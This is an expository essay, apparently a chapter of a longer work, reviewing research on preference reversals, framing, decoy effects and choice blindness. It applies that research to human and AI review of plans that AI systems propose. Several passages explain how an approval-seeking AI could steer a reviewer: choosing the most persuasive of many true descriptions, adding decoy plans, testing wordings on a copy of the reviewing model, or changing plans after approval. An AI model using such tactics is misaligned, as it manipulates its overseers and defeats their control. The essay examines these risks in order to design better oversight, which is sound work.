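In a third experiment, 14 men played for real money. They made each choice and set each price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Six still reversed every time they had chosen the likely bet, and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview with a student who had chosen the likely bet three times but ended up pricing it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Someone could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the likely bet, which he preferred, and buy that back for 400. The student would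 lose 150 points and own neither bet, and the trades could then be repeated. Of the 11 men who reversed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about this trick. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

The director might face a similar pair of plans. One would almost certainly cut the average wait by 20 minutes, and the other has a one-in-three chance of cutting it by an hour. An accurate forecast can include such odds. If the result for bets also holds for plans, the director will favor the second plan more when the AI asks how much each plan is worth than when it asks which one to carry out.

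### Attempts to explain it away

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen possible explanations, including that the students had no reason to think hard, that they bargained by habit when asked for a selling price, and that they distrusted experimenters who were psychologists. They then designed experiments to rule out as many as they could. Reversals followed 56% of choices of the likely bet among students on a flat payment, and 70% among those playing for money. Later economists have questioned whether money strengthened the effect, but it did not remove it.

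In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, who were used to betting. The reversals occurred even for bets that lose money on average. According to Collins and James (2015), reversals became less common in a later study, *The preference reversal phenomenon* by Grether and Cox (1996), which examined markets, repetition and feedback.

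None of this showed whether the fault lay in the choices or in the prices. People's choices might go round in a circle, in which case no ranking of the options could describe them, or their choices might be orderly and their prices wrong. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these possibilities by adding a sure sum of money. Take someone who chooses the likely bet over the long shot but prices the likely bet at $3.90 and the long shot at $7.50. Now offer them a choice between each bet and a certain $5. By their own prices, they should take the $5 over the likely bet and the long shot over the $5. If they do, their choices form a circle. If they do anything else, at least one price was wrong. The reversals divided up as follows:

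| Choices involving the sure $5 | What was wrong | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot over $5, and $5 over likely bet | Choices are circular | 10% |
| $5 over both bets | Long shot overpriced | 66% |
| Both bets over $5 | Likely bet underpriced | 6% |
| Likely bet over $5, and $5 over long shot | Both prices wrong | 18% |

Overpricing of the long shot therefore played a part in 84% of the reversals. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman also removed a technical objection to the usual method of using payment to get people to state honest prices. The reversals persisted when they used the prices only to see which bet each person ranked higher, and let the person play that bet.

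This is less of a problem for plan approval than circular choices would have been. Most of these people had a consistent order of preference, which showed in their choices but was distorted when they named a price. This doesn't mean that choices are always the better guide.

### Matching units and deciding reasons

Scale compatibility is the tendency to give an attribute more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. When people price a bet in dollars, a prize in dollars influences their answer more than the probability of winning does. The effect also appears outside gambling. In another 1990 study, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky asked people to predict how students would do in one course from their results in two others, one given as a grade and one as a class rank. Some people had to predict a grade and others a rank, and both groups relied more on the result given in the same form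 as their prediction.

Asking the director for the most the hospital should pay would therefore favour plans with large savings in pounds. Asking for a score out of ten would favour plans whose forecasts include a patient satisfaction figure out of ten. An AI could exploit this by converting a plan's best attribute into the units of the answer, without making the forecast any less accurate.

The prominence effect is the tendency for the attribute people consider most important to have more influence when they choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 2012, reprinted from 1988) illustrates it with two road safety programmes. One would hold deaths to 500 a year for $55 million, and the other to 570 a year for $12 million. When people chose between them, 67% took the programme with fewer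 deaths. Other people saw the same programmes with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme with fewer deaths.

The more expensive programme saves 70 more lives for another $43 million, or about $614,000 per life. Most people who chose between the programmes thought that was worth paying, while nearly everyone who filled in a figure implied it was too much. People need a reason to choose one programme over the other, and "it saves more lives" is a good one. Filling in a figure makes them trade money against lives directly, so money, the less important attribute, counts for more.

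Now suppose the director compares the nurse plan, which causes three extra deaths, with new treatment rooms that cause none but cost £4 million a year more. If prominence works as it did with the roads, a director who chooses between them will tend to take the treatment rooms. A director who scores each plan will probably give the £4 million more weight, and may score the nurse plan higher. Scoring the plans one at a time would also reduce the weight given to attributes that are hard to evaluate, as it did with the CD changers.

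A yes-or-no verdict on a single plan is probably like choosing in this respect, because the director has to justify it, but the road safety experiment did not test this. If such verdicts are like choosing, a veto should work best against plans that do badly on the attribute everyone agrees is most important. It would work less well against a plan that causes no deaths but is somewhat worse on staff workload, privacy and cost, because no single objection would seem serious enough to stop it.

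### Accepting and rejecting

Someone with a veto can look for plans to approve or for plans to turn down. Logically these are the same task, but in 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir argued that people do them differently. His best-known problem described two parents in a custody dispute. One was average in every respect. The other had a very close relationship with the child and a good income, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. 64% of people picked the second parent when asked who should get custody, and 55% picked that parent when asked who should be denied it. If the wording made no difference, the two figures would add up to about 100%, but they add up to 119%.

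Shafir attributed this to compatibility between an option's features and the task. On this account, people look for reasons to choose when choosing and reasons to reject when rejecting, so an option with striking merits and faults tends to be both chosen and rejected. Large AI plans would often have both. If Shafir was right, people would tend to pick such a plan both when asked "Which of these should go ahead?" and when asked "Which of these should be stopped?"

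In *Accentuation and compatibility* (2021), Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people recruited online, using preregistered methods. Two problems, both about lotteries, gave results like Shafir's, two gave the opposite result, and four showed no effect. The average effect over all eight was d = −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.03), compared with 0.32 in the original. In the custody problem, the two percentages now added up to 101.8%.

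An earlier replication project, Many Labs 2, had already failed to reproduce the custody result. Shafir replied that it had tested only one problem of the eight, had not varied the order of the options, and had used descriptions whose meaning might have changed since the 1990s. The 2021 study met the first two objections. It also found a regular pattern in the old descriptions, which makes the third less likely. The pattern appears when the answers to both questions are expressed as the share of people who ended up with the option that had more good and bad features:

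| Problem | Asked to choose | Asked to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | 54.3% | 52.5% |
| First pair of lotteries | 81.7% | 68.7% |
| Second pair of lotteries | 85.2% | 66.6% |
| Two election candidates | 9.3% | 29.1% |

Popular options did less well when people rejected than when they chose, and the unpopular candidate did better. This fits Douglas Wedell's 1997 idea of accentuation. He proposed that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so when choosing they give more weight to any difference between the options, and the better option wins by more.

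Simple confusion would produce similar figures. If one person in five misread the rejection question and picked the option they liked, the right-hand column would show about 53, 69, 71 and 26%. Chandrashekar and colleagues report that excluding inattentive participants did not change their findings, which is some evidence against confusion. But either explanation is a problem for relying on a veto, because a candidate whom only 9% of people would have chosen survived 29% of the time when the task was to reject someone.

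In nearly all these problems, rejecting one option meant keeping the other. The experiments do not cover a director who rejects the only plan on offer and so keeps the hospital as it is. Work on shortlists comes closer, because people can keep as many items as they like. In 1997 Ilan Yaniv and Yaacov Schul gave people questions with many possible answers. Some marked the answers that might be right, and others crossed out those that were probably wrong. The second group kept more answers. People seem to take no action on items they are unsure about, so a director who ticks the acceptable plans would probably approve fewer than one who crosses out the unacceptable ones. If the aim is to stop bad plans, the screen should require an action to approve a plan and none to refuse it.

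### Ratings and rankings of AI outputs

AI companies ask large numbers of people these questions for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the simulated backflip, with a language model's answers in place of video clips. Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the choice between rankings and ratings the largest decision in collecting such data. Developers usually train on rankings, in which people say which of several answers is better, and keep ratings as extra information. Chat applications often ask for a thumbs up or a thumbs down on one answer, which is close to accepting or rejecting a single plan. Lambert adds that researchers have hardly studied how small changes to the interface affect people's judgments.

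An early measurement suggested that the format matters a great deal. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that people's ratings and rankings of the same pairs of answers, collected separately, disagreed on 58% of the pairs. When GPT-3.5-Turbo, a language model, was given the same tasks, its ratings and rankings disagreed on 59.4%. The human figure probably overstates the effect of format, because someone can give two answers the same rating and still slightly prefer one. Also, if different people did the rating and the ranking, some of the disagreement was between people rather than methods.

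The study's other result is harder to dismiss. The researchers built one system that picked answers using the ratings and another that used the rankings. Evaluators who ranked answers preferred the system built on rankings, and those who rated answers preferred the one built on ratings, so the winner depended on the form of the question.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) connects such disagreements to the older experiments on bets and argues that developers should not treat them all alike. A person's answers sometimes vary because they are weighing real considerations against each other, and sometimes because the order or surface wording of the options has changed. A model trained on answers of the second kind learns to follow incidental features of how the options were presented.

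### A third plan

An AI can also change a choice between two plans by adding a third. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed that people choose an option more often when a worse version of it is added, even if nobody wants the worse version. Suppose the director is torn between the nurse plan and the treatment rooms, and the AI adds a version of the nurse plan that costs more and shortens the wait by less. The director will not pick the new plan, but it makes the original nurse plan look better by comparison. Studies published in 2014 found the effect mainly when the options were described by a few numbers, and often did not find it when people saw pictures or tried the products. The effect is still a concern here, because a table of waits, costs and deaths describes the plans by a few numbers.

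Near-copies of an option cause a different problem, even when people are consistent. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of choosing a favourite pet. If half of all people prefer dogs, half should still pick "dog" when "feline" is added to a list of "dog" and "cat". But the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for pairs of clips, extended to three options of equal value, predicts that only a third will. It assumes that a new option takes votes from all the others in proportion to their shares, an assumption called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

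The mistake can make a majority preference look like a minority one. Suppose 70% of people prefer detailed answers to short ones, and everyone chooses the best of three detailed answers and one short one. The detailed answers split the 70% and get about 23% each, while the short one gets 30%. A program using the formula would rate short answers as better. Xu and colleagues obtained this result with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from the wordier GPT-4. A hospital board voting on three versions of the nurse plan and one plan for treatment rooms could go wrong in the same way. Voting on two plans at a time would avoid the problem.

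Having another AI make the comparison does not remove the influence of extra options. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on tasks that included sorting banking queries into categories. Adding one unrelated or loosely similar category changed its top choice on 5–6% of the banking queries, and adding a near-copy changed it on 15%. For queries where the choice was already close, the figures were 14–16% and 31%. Jev's overall accuracy barely changed, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

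### Changing the screen, the training or the question

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on how the design of a review affects its result. Participants learned a simple game in which a delivery vehicle crosses a grid, losing 1 point for every move and gaining 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. They then watched pairs of short paths and said which was better.

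There are two sensible ways to answer. One is to add up the points scored within the path, which the researchers call partial return. The other is to measure how far the path's decisions fell short of the best possible ones, which they call regret. Suppose the destination is ten moves away. One vehicle makes three moves in the wrong direction and collects two coins, for a total of −1. The other makes three moves towards the destination, for a total of −3. The first path scores more but leaves its vehicle 13 moves from the destination, so the best final total it can reach is 36, while the second vehicle can still finish with 40. Hospital plans pose the same problem whenever a forecast stops after a year, because the director can judge either the year's results or the position the hospital is in at the end of it.

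Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to steer people towards one standard or the other while keeping the points in the game the same. They first showed one group the points for each path, another group the regret, and a third group neither, with about 40 people in each. Both groups that saw a figure moved significantly towards using it, though nobody had told them to.

In the next experiment, groups of ten people learned to add up points, to calculate regret, or neither, and then judged 50 pairs. Both kinds of training made people's judgments follow the quantity they had learned more closely. When other groups had the same training but then judged a different game, with a spaceship, only the training in adding up points still had a measurable effect. People trained to calculate regret said they found it harder to concentrate and to apply what they had learned. The untrained group also already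 judged largely by regret, which left less room for regret training to change people's judgments.

The last intervention changed only the question, with nine people in each group. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes produced a small but statistically significant shift towards points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved answers towards regret, but chance could explain that shift.

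Each group had only nine or ten people, and the statistical tests treat each person's judgements as independent of one another, so the results for training and wording are less certain than they look. The display experiment is more reliable. It is also the most similar to plan approval, because an AI that presents a forecast has to decide which totals to show beside it.

The researchers see this influence as useful because it can make people's answers fit the assumptions about them built into a learning program. But it does not always help. Although people's answers fitted the points standard better after they learned to judge by it, a program that learned from those answers performed worse than one that learned from untrained people.

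The effect of a question's wording is also hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked ten people which path they would "prefer to start with", intending them to consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it had scored. The wording had no significant effect of that kind, but it did shift people significantly towards judging the quality of the decisions, which a different question was meant to encourage.

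## Does the wording of an outcome change the verdict?

Even if the hospital always asks the director for a yes or a no, the AI still has to describe the outcome, and many different descriptions can be accurate. A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by describing the same facts differently. It violates description invariance, the first of the two consistency requirements.

The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that a disease threatened to kill 600 people and that the government could respond with one of two programmes. One group of 152 students read about the lives each programme would save, and another group of 155 read about the deaths. The percentages show how many chose each programme:

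| Description | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved: 72% | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is: 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die: 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die: 78% |

Both groups chose between the same two programmes, since saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die. Participants also had to assume that the estimates were exact, so doubts about the forecast should not explain the difference. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

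### Prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, the outcome they treat as neutral. "200 people will be saved" suggests a reference point where everybody dies, and "400 people will die" suggests one where everybody lives.

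A value function then turns the gain or loss into a subjective value. It is concave for gains, so each further life saved adds a little less than the one before. It is convex for losses, so each further death also adds a little less. It is steeper for losses, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives the formula that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, with typical values for its parameters:

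v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, but the value function alone is enough to produce the reversal:

| Description | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | v(200) = 106 | 1/3 × v(600) = 93 |
| Deaths | v(−400) = −439 | 2/3 × v(−600) = −418 |

The sure programme has the higher value in the first row and the gamble in the second. The curvature alone causes this switch, because the factor of 2.25 multiplies both losses equally and so cannot change which is worse.

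That factor matters when a presenter can turn a gain into a loss by changing the reference point. The nurse plan would cut the average wait from four hours to two and a half. Compared with the current wait, this is a gain of 90 minutes, worth 52 by the same formula. Compared with the 90-minute wait under a more expensive plan, it is a loss of 60 minutes, worth −83.

A presenter can also change a decision by splitting it in two. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices to make together. In the first, 84% took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Combined, the popular options give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular options give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whether you win or lose. When 86 other people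 saw the combined totals, all of them chose the better combination. A director who approves the staffing changes and the new clinic separately might end up with a plan they would have rejected as a whole.

As Kühberger points out, prospect theory predicts that everybody will take the sure gain and gamble on the loss, but about a quarter of people in each group did the opposite. In a 2023 comparison of four formal models, most people's choices fitted a mixture of the models.

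### How large the effect is

Psychologists distinguish three kinds of framing, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

- Risky-choice framing describes a sure option and a gamble as gains or as losses, as in the disease problem.
- Attribute framing describes one feature of one option positively or negatively, such as "85% of patients survive" or "15% of patients die".
- Goal framing describes either the benefit of doing something or the harm of not doing it, such as "approve this plan and waits will fall" or "reject it and waits will stay long".

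Risky-choice framing has the strongest support. Kühberger reports an effect of d = 0.60 from the first Many Labs project, roughly the difference between 36% and 64% of people choosing an option. Selective publication could not inflate that figure, because many laboratories repeated the same experiments and pooled all their results. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries produced a similar figure. A 2018 meta-analysis that corrected for selective publication found an effect of 0.52, though it ranged from 0.16 to 0.91 depending on how researchers set up the problem. Many Labs 2 repeated a different problem from the 1981 paper, about whether people would make a trip to save the same sum on a cheap or an expensive item, and also found an effect, though a smaller one than in the original.

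But the original disease experiment exaggerated the effect of wording. The share of people choosing the sure programme differed by 50 percentage points between the two descriptions, while a 1999 meta-analysis of similar problems found a gap of 22 points. In 2022 DeKay and colleagues varied the subject, numbers, probabilities and layout, and found an average gap of about 26 points. If that figure applied to the director's decisions, the description would determine the choice for about a quarter of reviewers, and most of the others would choose the same option either way.

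Having seen a problem before does not seem to protect people from framing. In *Online panels in social science research*, about a quarter of the workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk said they had seen the disease problem before, and the effect was no smaller among people who had. Researchers have also looked for traits that make people resist framing, but Kühberger finds no consistent link with thinking style and little effect of skill with numbers, so a hospital could not easily recruit a director who is immune.

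The director usually judges one plan with a definite forecast, which is closest to attribute framing. Many experiments have found attribute framing effects, but Kühberger knew of only one relevant meta-analysis, covering 25 studies of food. The overall effect was 0.47, with 0.82 for people's attitudes to the food and 0.05 for what they intended to do. A verdict on a plan is partly an opinion and partly a decision to act, so it is hard to say which figure is the better guide. The effect shrinks or disappears when people have tasted the food, but a director cannot experience the planned year on the wards before approving it.

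Goal framing is much less of a concern. Meta-analyses of persuasive messages put its effect at around 0.10 or find none at all.

### "At least 200 people will be saved"

The psychologist David Mandel argued that the two descriptions in the disease problem do not mean the same thing to readers. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" could mean at least 400. On that reading, the first programme is better than the second, and people are right to treat them differently.

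*Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) describes an experiment in which Mandel asked people how they had understood the number. 64% said they had read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". Only the "at least" group showed a framing effect.

Adding the word "exactly" tests the "at least" reading. When Mandel added it in another experiment, the gap between the descriptions fell from 32 points to 16, but with about 38 people in each group, chance could explain the fall. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the test with about 98 people per group and still found a strong framing effect. They also report that a colleague, Uri Simonsohn, uses the word in a classroom version every year. In two years' classes, with 250 students in all, 63% chose the certain option when it was described as saving exactly 200 people, and 25% chose it when it was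 described as letting exactly 400 die. That 38-point gap is larger than in most replications of the original wording, so the "at least" reading probably accounts for little of the effect.

A related objection, which has held up better, is that the descriptions of the sure programme are incomplete. One leaves out the 400 who die and the other leaves out the 200 who live, so the programme sounds purely good in one version and purely bad in the other. The descriptions of the gamble mention both possibilities. Kühberger found in 1995 that the framing effect disappeared when he completed the descriptions of the sure programme, and Mandel later found the same.

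DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested this on a larger scale. They wrote versions of each option that mentioned only the good side, only the bad side or both, and compared all the combinations. The framing effect grew, disappeared or reversed depending on what each description left out. When every description was complete, the effect was about half its usual size. It was statistically significant in their two larger samples, of 906 and 1,697 people, but not in a sample of 521 students. Incomplete descriptions seem to cause about half of the standard effect. Earlier studies may have found no effect with complete descriptions because they were too small to detect the other half.

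### What a choice of words can reveal

Even when two descriptions are logically equivalent, a speaker's choice between them can convey information. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues call this information leakage in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (2025). For example, people are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, and a doctor who says that 85% of patients survive a treatment may be implying that this is better than usual.

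Sher and McKenzie had tested the idea with descriptions of a research team. An earlier study had shown that people gave a team more money when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie instead told people about either an impressive or an unimpressive team and asked them to describe its record to a manager. People were more likely to mention the successes when the team was impressive, so a manager who hears about successes has some reason to think well of the team.

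This could justify much of the effect of attribute framing, though nobody has measured how much. It is a weaker justification for the framing effect in the disease problem. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that both programmes in that problem share the same frame, so it is unclear why describing outcomes as lives saved should favour the sure programme over the gamble.

Information leakage gives more reason to distrust plan approval than to trust it. People can infer facts from a speaker's wording only if the speaker chose the words in response to those facts. An AI that developers have trained to win approval may write "98.9% of patients survive" about every plan, whether that rate is better or worse than usual for such a hospital. The director's inference would be sensible if a colleague had written the sentence, but it would be wrong when the sentence comes from this AI.

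McKenzie and colleagues also argue that people's values are often too imprecise to rank every pair of options. Suppose the director thinks preventing a death is worth between £1 million and £3 million, and a plan would cost £2 million for each death it prevents. Neither approving nor rejecting the plan would be a mistake, so it isn't irrational for the director's answer to depend on the wording. But whoever writes the description then determines whether each plan in that range is approved.

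### Showing both frames

If each frame shifts the verdict in a different direction, the natural remedy is to show the director both, though the results depend on how the presenter does this.

Stating both the survivors and the deaths in one sentence seems to reduce the framing effect. When James Druckman told people in 2001 that under the sure programme 200 people would be saved and 400 would die, the effect disappeared, though DeKay and Dou's results suggest that it would really have fallen by only about half. For the hospital, the combined sentence would be "2,967 patients will survive and 33 will die, compared with 2,970 and 30 now."

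Showing people one frame after the other works less well. McKenzie and colleagues had people rate the same ground beef twice, once as "85% lean" and once as "15% fat", and 45% gave it different ratings. When the researchers then showed the two descriptions side by side and explained that only the wording differed, just 15% of participants changed a rating. On average, those who had answered inconsistently thought it was slightly reasonable to do so. After reading arguments for and against consistency, only another 2% changed their ratings.

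The disease problem gave similar results. When the same people read both versions in turn, 71% chose the sure programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved and 55% when they were described as deaths. About 20% changed their answer. These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a fairly hard comprehension question. In an earlier study, Deborah Frisch asked people who had changed their answer whether they ought to treat the two versions alike. In one experiment 69% said yes, and in another 47% did.

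A director who reads both versions may therefore notice the inconsistency and see no reason to resolve it. If the director's answer changes, an AI system could treat the plan as a close call and collect more information before acting. That would be more useful than assuming the second answer corrected the first.

### Choosing the best of many descriptions

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers randomly chose which description each person read. An AI seeking approval for a plan can instead write many accurate descriptions of it and show the director the one most likely to persuade them.

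Suppose the approval rates of the possible descriptions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. This spread is invented but plausible, since the two versions of the disease problem are 22 to 26 points apart and so lie 11 to 13 points from their midpoint. The expected approval rate of the best of n descriptions is

50 + 10 × eₙ,

where eₙ is the expected value of the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

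| Descriptions to choose from | eₙ | Expected approval rate of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 56% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 65% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75% |

By choosing the best of ten descriptions, the AI can raise approval by 15 points without saying anything false, and choosing from a hundred raises it by 25. This also works for bad plans. If a dangerous plan has an average approval rate of 20% across descriptions, with a standard deviation of 8 points, the best of ten descriptions raises that to about 32% and the best of a hundred to about 40%. With the best of a hundred, the director would approve twice as many such plans as with an average description.

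These figures assume the AI can predict exactly how often people would approve each description. If its predictions correlate at only 0.5 with the true rates, the gain halves, and people approve the description it ranks highest out of ten about 58% of the time. The descriptions also have to differ in ways that matter to the reader. Approval rates for a hundred small variations on one sentence would have a much narrower spread.

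Random variation in wording does far less harm than choosing the most favorable wording. If the AI picked one of the ten descriptions at random for each plan, some plans would get more approval and others less, but the average approval rate over many plans would stay at 50%. Choosing the best description raises approval for every plan, so the errors don't cancel. Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all read the same description. If 10,000 people read the best of the ten, about 6,500 would approve, giving a very precise estimate that is still about 15 percentage points too high.

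A developer who rewards an AI for each approved plan also rewards the way that plan was described, so training will make such descriptions more common even if nobody intends it.

The hospital could remove much of the advantage by fixing the format before the AI starts planning. The format would set the order of the attributes, the units and the comparison, and require every survival figure to appear with the matching figure for deaths. The hospital could also check the wording afterwards. *JANUS* (2026) offers one method, which compares each sentence an AI has written with the fact behind it and with the goal of the institution the AI is writing for. A sentence scores 1 if its wording favours the goal more than a neutral statement of the fact would, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it works against the goal. Softening bad news or adding reassurance counts as favouring the goal, even if everything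 in the sentence is true. But another language model assigns the scores, and wording can sway language models too.

### Framing and AI reviewers

Developers already use language models to judge the outputs of other models, and could use them to review plans before a person does, or instead of a person. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models the same questions in positive and negative form. For instance, they asked whether a response gave usable guidance towards a forbidden goal, and separately whether it avoided doing so. A consistent judge would answer yes to one and no to the other.

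Every model sometimes gave contradictory answers, at rates from 5.7% for GPT-5-mini to 66% for the smallest LLaMA model. GPT-5 averaged 5.8%, but reached 10.7% on the questions about forbidden guidance, which are the most similar to a safety veto. LLaMA models tended to answer yes to both forms of a question, while OpenAI's models tended to answer no. A developer who asks "Is this plan safe?" and one who asks "Is this plan unsafe?" could thus get different miss rates (shares of bad plans approved) from the same model. Hwang, Lee and colleagues note that negating a question is not the same as describing an outcome as a gain or a loss, and some of the contradictions may come from models misreading the word "not".

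In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models change their decisions when a case is reworded but its facts stay the same. The cases included medical triage, moral dilemmas and US Supreme Court decisions, each with two possible answers. They rewrote each case to favour the answer the model had not given, by appealing to a different value, stressing short-term effects or making the language more vivid. Across all the rewrites, three small models changed their decisions 22%, 29% and 32% of the time.

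Framing doesn't account for all of that, because the models' decisions also changed when the researchers only paraphrased a case. Appeals to a different value changed 36–47% of decisions, compared with 18–22% for paraphrases. Vivid language changed no more decisions than paraphrasing did. Telling the models to judge objectively raised the overall rate of changed decisions to 51–53%, about what coin tosses would produce. A method that altered the models' internal activations lowered it to 13–21%.

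*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem in which individual and group interests conflicted. They chose a given option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% of the time in the other. That gap is more than twice the usual one for people in the disease problem, though the two problems are too different for a direct comparison.

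An AI reviewer's stated reasons may not show that the wording affected its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), language models compared pairs of answers labeled by author. Swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" between the two answers shifted the models' choices by 18 percentage points, but their explanations almost never mentioned the labels.

These tests predate the strongest current models, which may be more consistent. AI reviewers also have a practical advantage over people, because a developer can show the same plan to fresh copies of a model in several wordings and refer it to a person whenever the answers conflict. But a planner with access to the reviewing model can try a hundred descriptions of its plan on a copy and submit one that the copy approves. With a human director, it would have to guess which description would be persuasive.

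## Do people notice when the outcome they chose has been replaced?

Even with fair wording, the plan a hospital carries out may differ from the one its director approved. The AI may revise it after approval, or a long document may go through several versions, each with an accurate forecast. A director who remembers what they accepted should be able to object to the change. Psychologists have tested this kind of memory by secretly swapping what people chose for what they rejected, and most people raise no objection. Choice blindness is the failure to notice such a swap.

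### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter held up two cards, each hiding a second card that showed the other face. After the participant pointed to one, the experimenter laid the pictures face down and slid a card to the participant. For three of the pairs, this was the hidden card, so participants picked up the face they had just rejected. The experimenter then asked why they had chosen it.

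The researchers analysed 354 swaps, after excluding two people who saw through a clumsy version of the trick. People noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. At the end, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, explained the trick and let people pick out any faces they thought had changed. Counting all of these later reports, people noticed at most 26% of the swaps. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more than those with two or five seconds, but they still missed most of the swaps.

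The researchers also asked people who had noticed nothing whether they would spot the trick in a hypothetical experiment, and 84% said they would. A director's confidence that they would notice a changed plan is therefore weak evidence that they would.

People explained choices they had not made in much the same way as their real ones. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Some participants gave a reason that could apply only to the face they had rejected. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011), a later review, describes a participant who said they liked the woman's earrings, although the woman they had chosen wore none. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving a false account of one's own reasons. Other participants gave reasons that fitted only their original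 choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a woman who was not smiling. These people still remembered something about the first face, but they did not object to the second.

### Jam, morals and votes

Few people care much which of two strangers is more attractive, so the same researchers also tested other choices. For *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010), they set up a tasting stand in a Swedish supermarket, where 180 shoppers compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, so an experimenter could turn it over and present the rejected product as the chosen one. Shoppers noticed no more than half of the swaps, even between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam or between mango and aniseed tea. The researchers had promised half the shoppers their chosen product as a gift, expecting them to pay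 more attention. The promise made no difference for jam, and for tea the shoppers who expected a gift noticed only 20% of the swaps, compared with 46% for the others.

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a slip of paper carrying two of the original statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original view.

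In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) surveyed people in the last weeks of Sweden's 2010 election campaign on 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. For 113 participants, an experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet that favoured the other side and stuck it over the original. The new sheet changed about seven answers per person, and the experimenter asked participants to explain about four of those.

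| What people had chosen | Swaps noticed at once | Swaps noticed in all |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 13% | 26% |
| Jam | 14% | 33% |
| Tea | 14% | 32% |
| Moral statements | 41% | 47% |
| Political answers | 22% | not given |

Definitions of noticing vary somewhat. The number who noticed in the jam and tea tests includes shoppers who said only that the second sample seemed stronger or sweeter.

The political survey also shows that a correction may achieve little. Just over half of the participants corrected at least one altered answer, but these participants assumed that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one suspected the experimenter. When the experimenter then added up the answers, 92% of all participants accepted a total that put them on the opposite side from where they started. Similarly, a director could mistake a wrong figure in a revised plan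 for a typing error, correct it, and accept the rest of the revision.

### What people prefer after a swap

*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) provides evidence that people's first choices reflected real preferences. The researchers repeated the card trick with 40 people, then showed them every pair again without any swaps. For pairs where the experimenter had handed over the face they chose, people chose the same face again 93% of the time. Arbitrary choices would have matched about 50% of the time.

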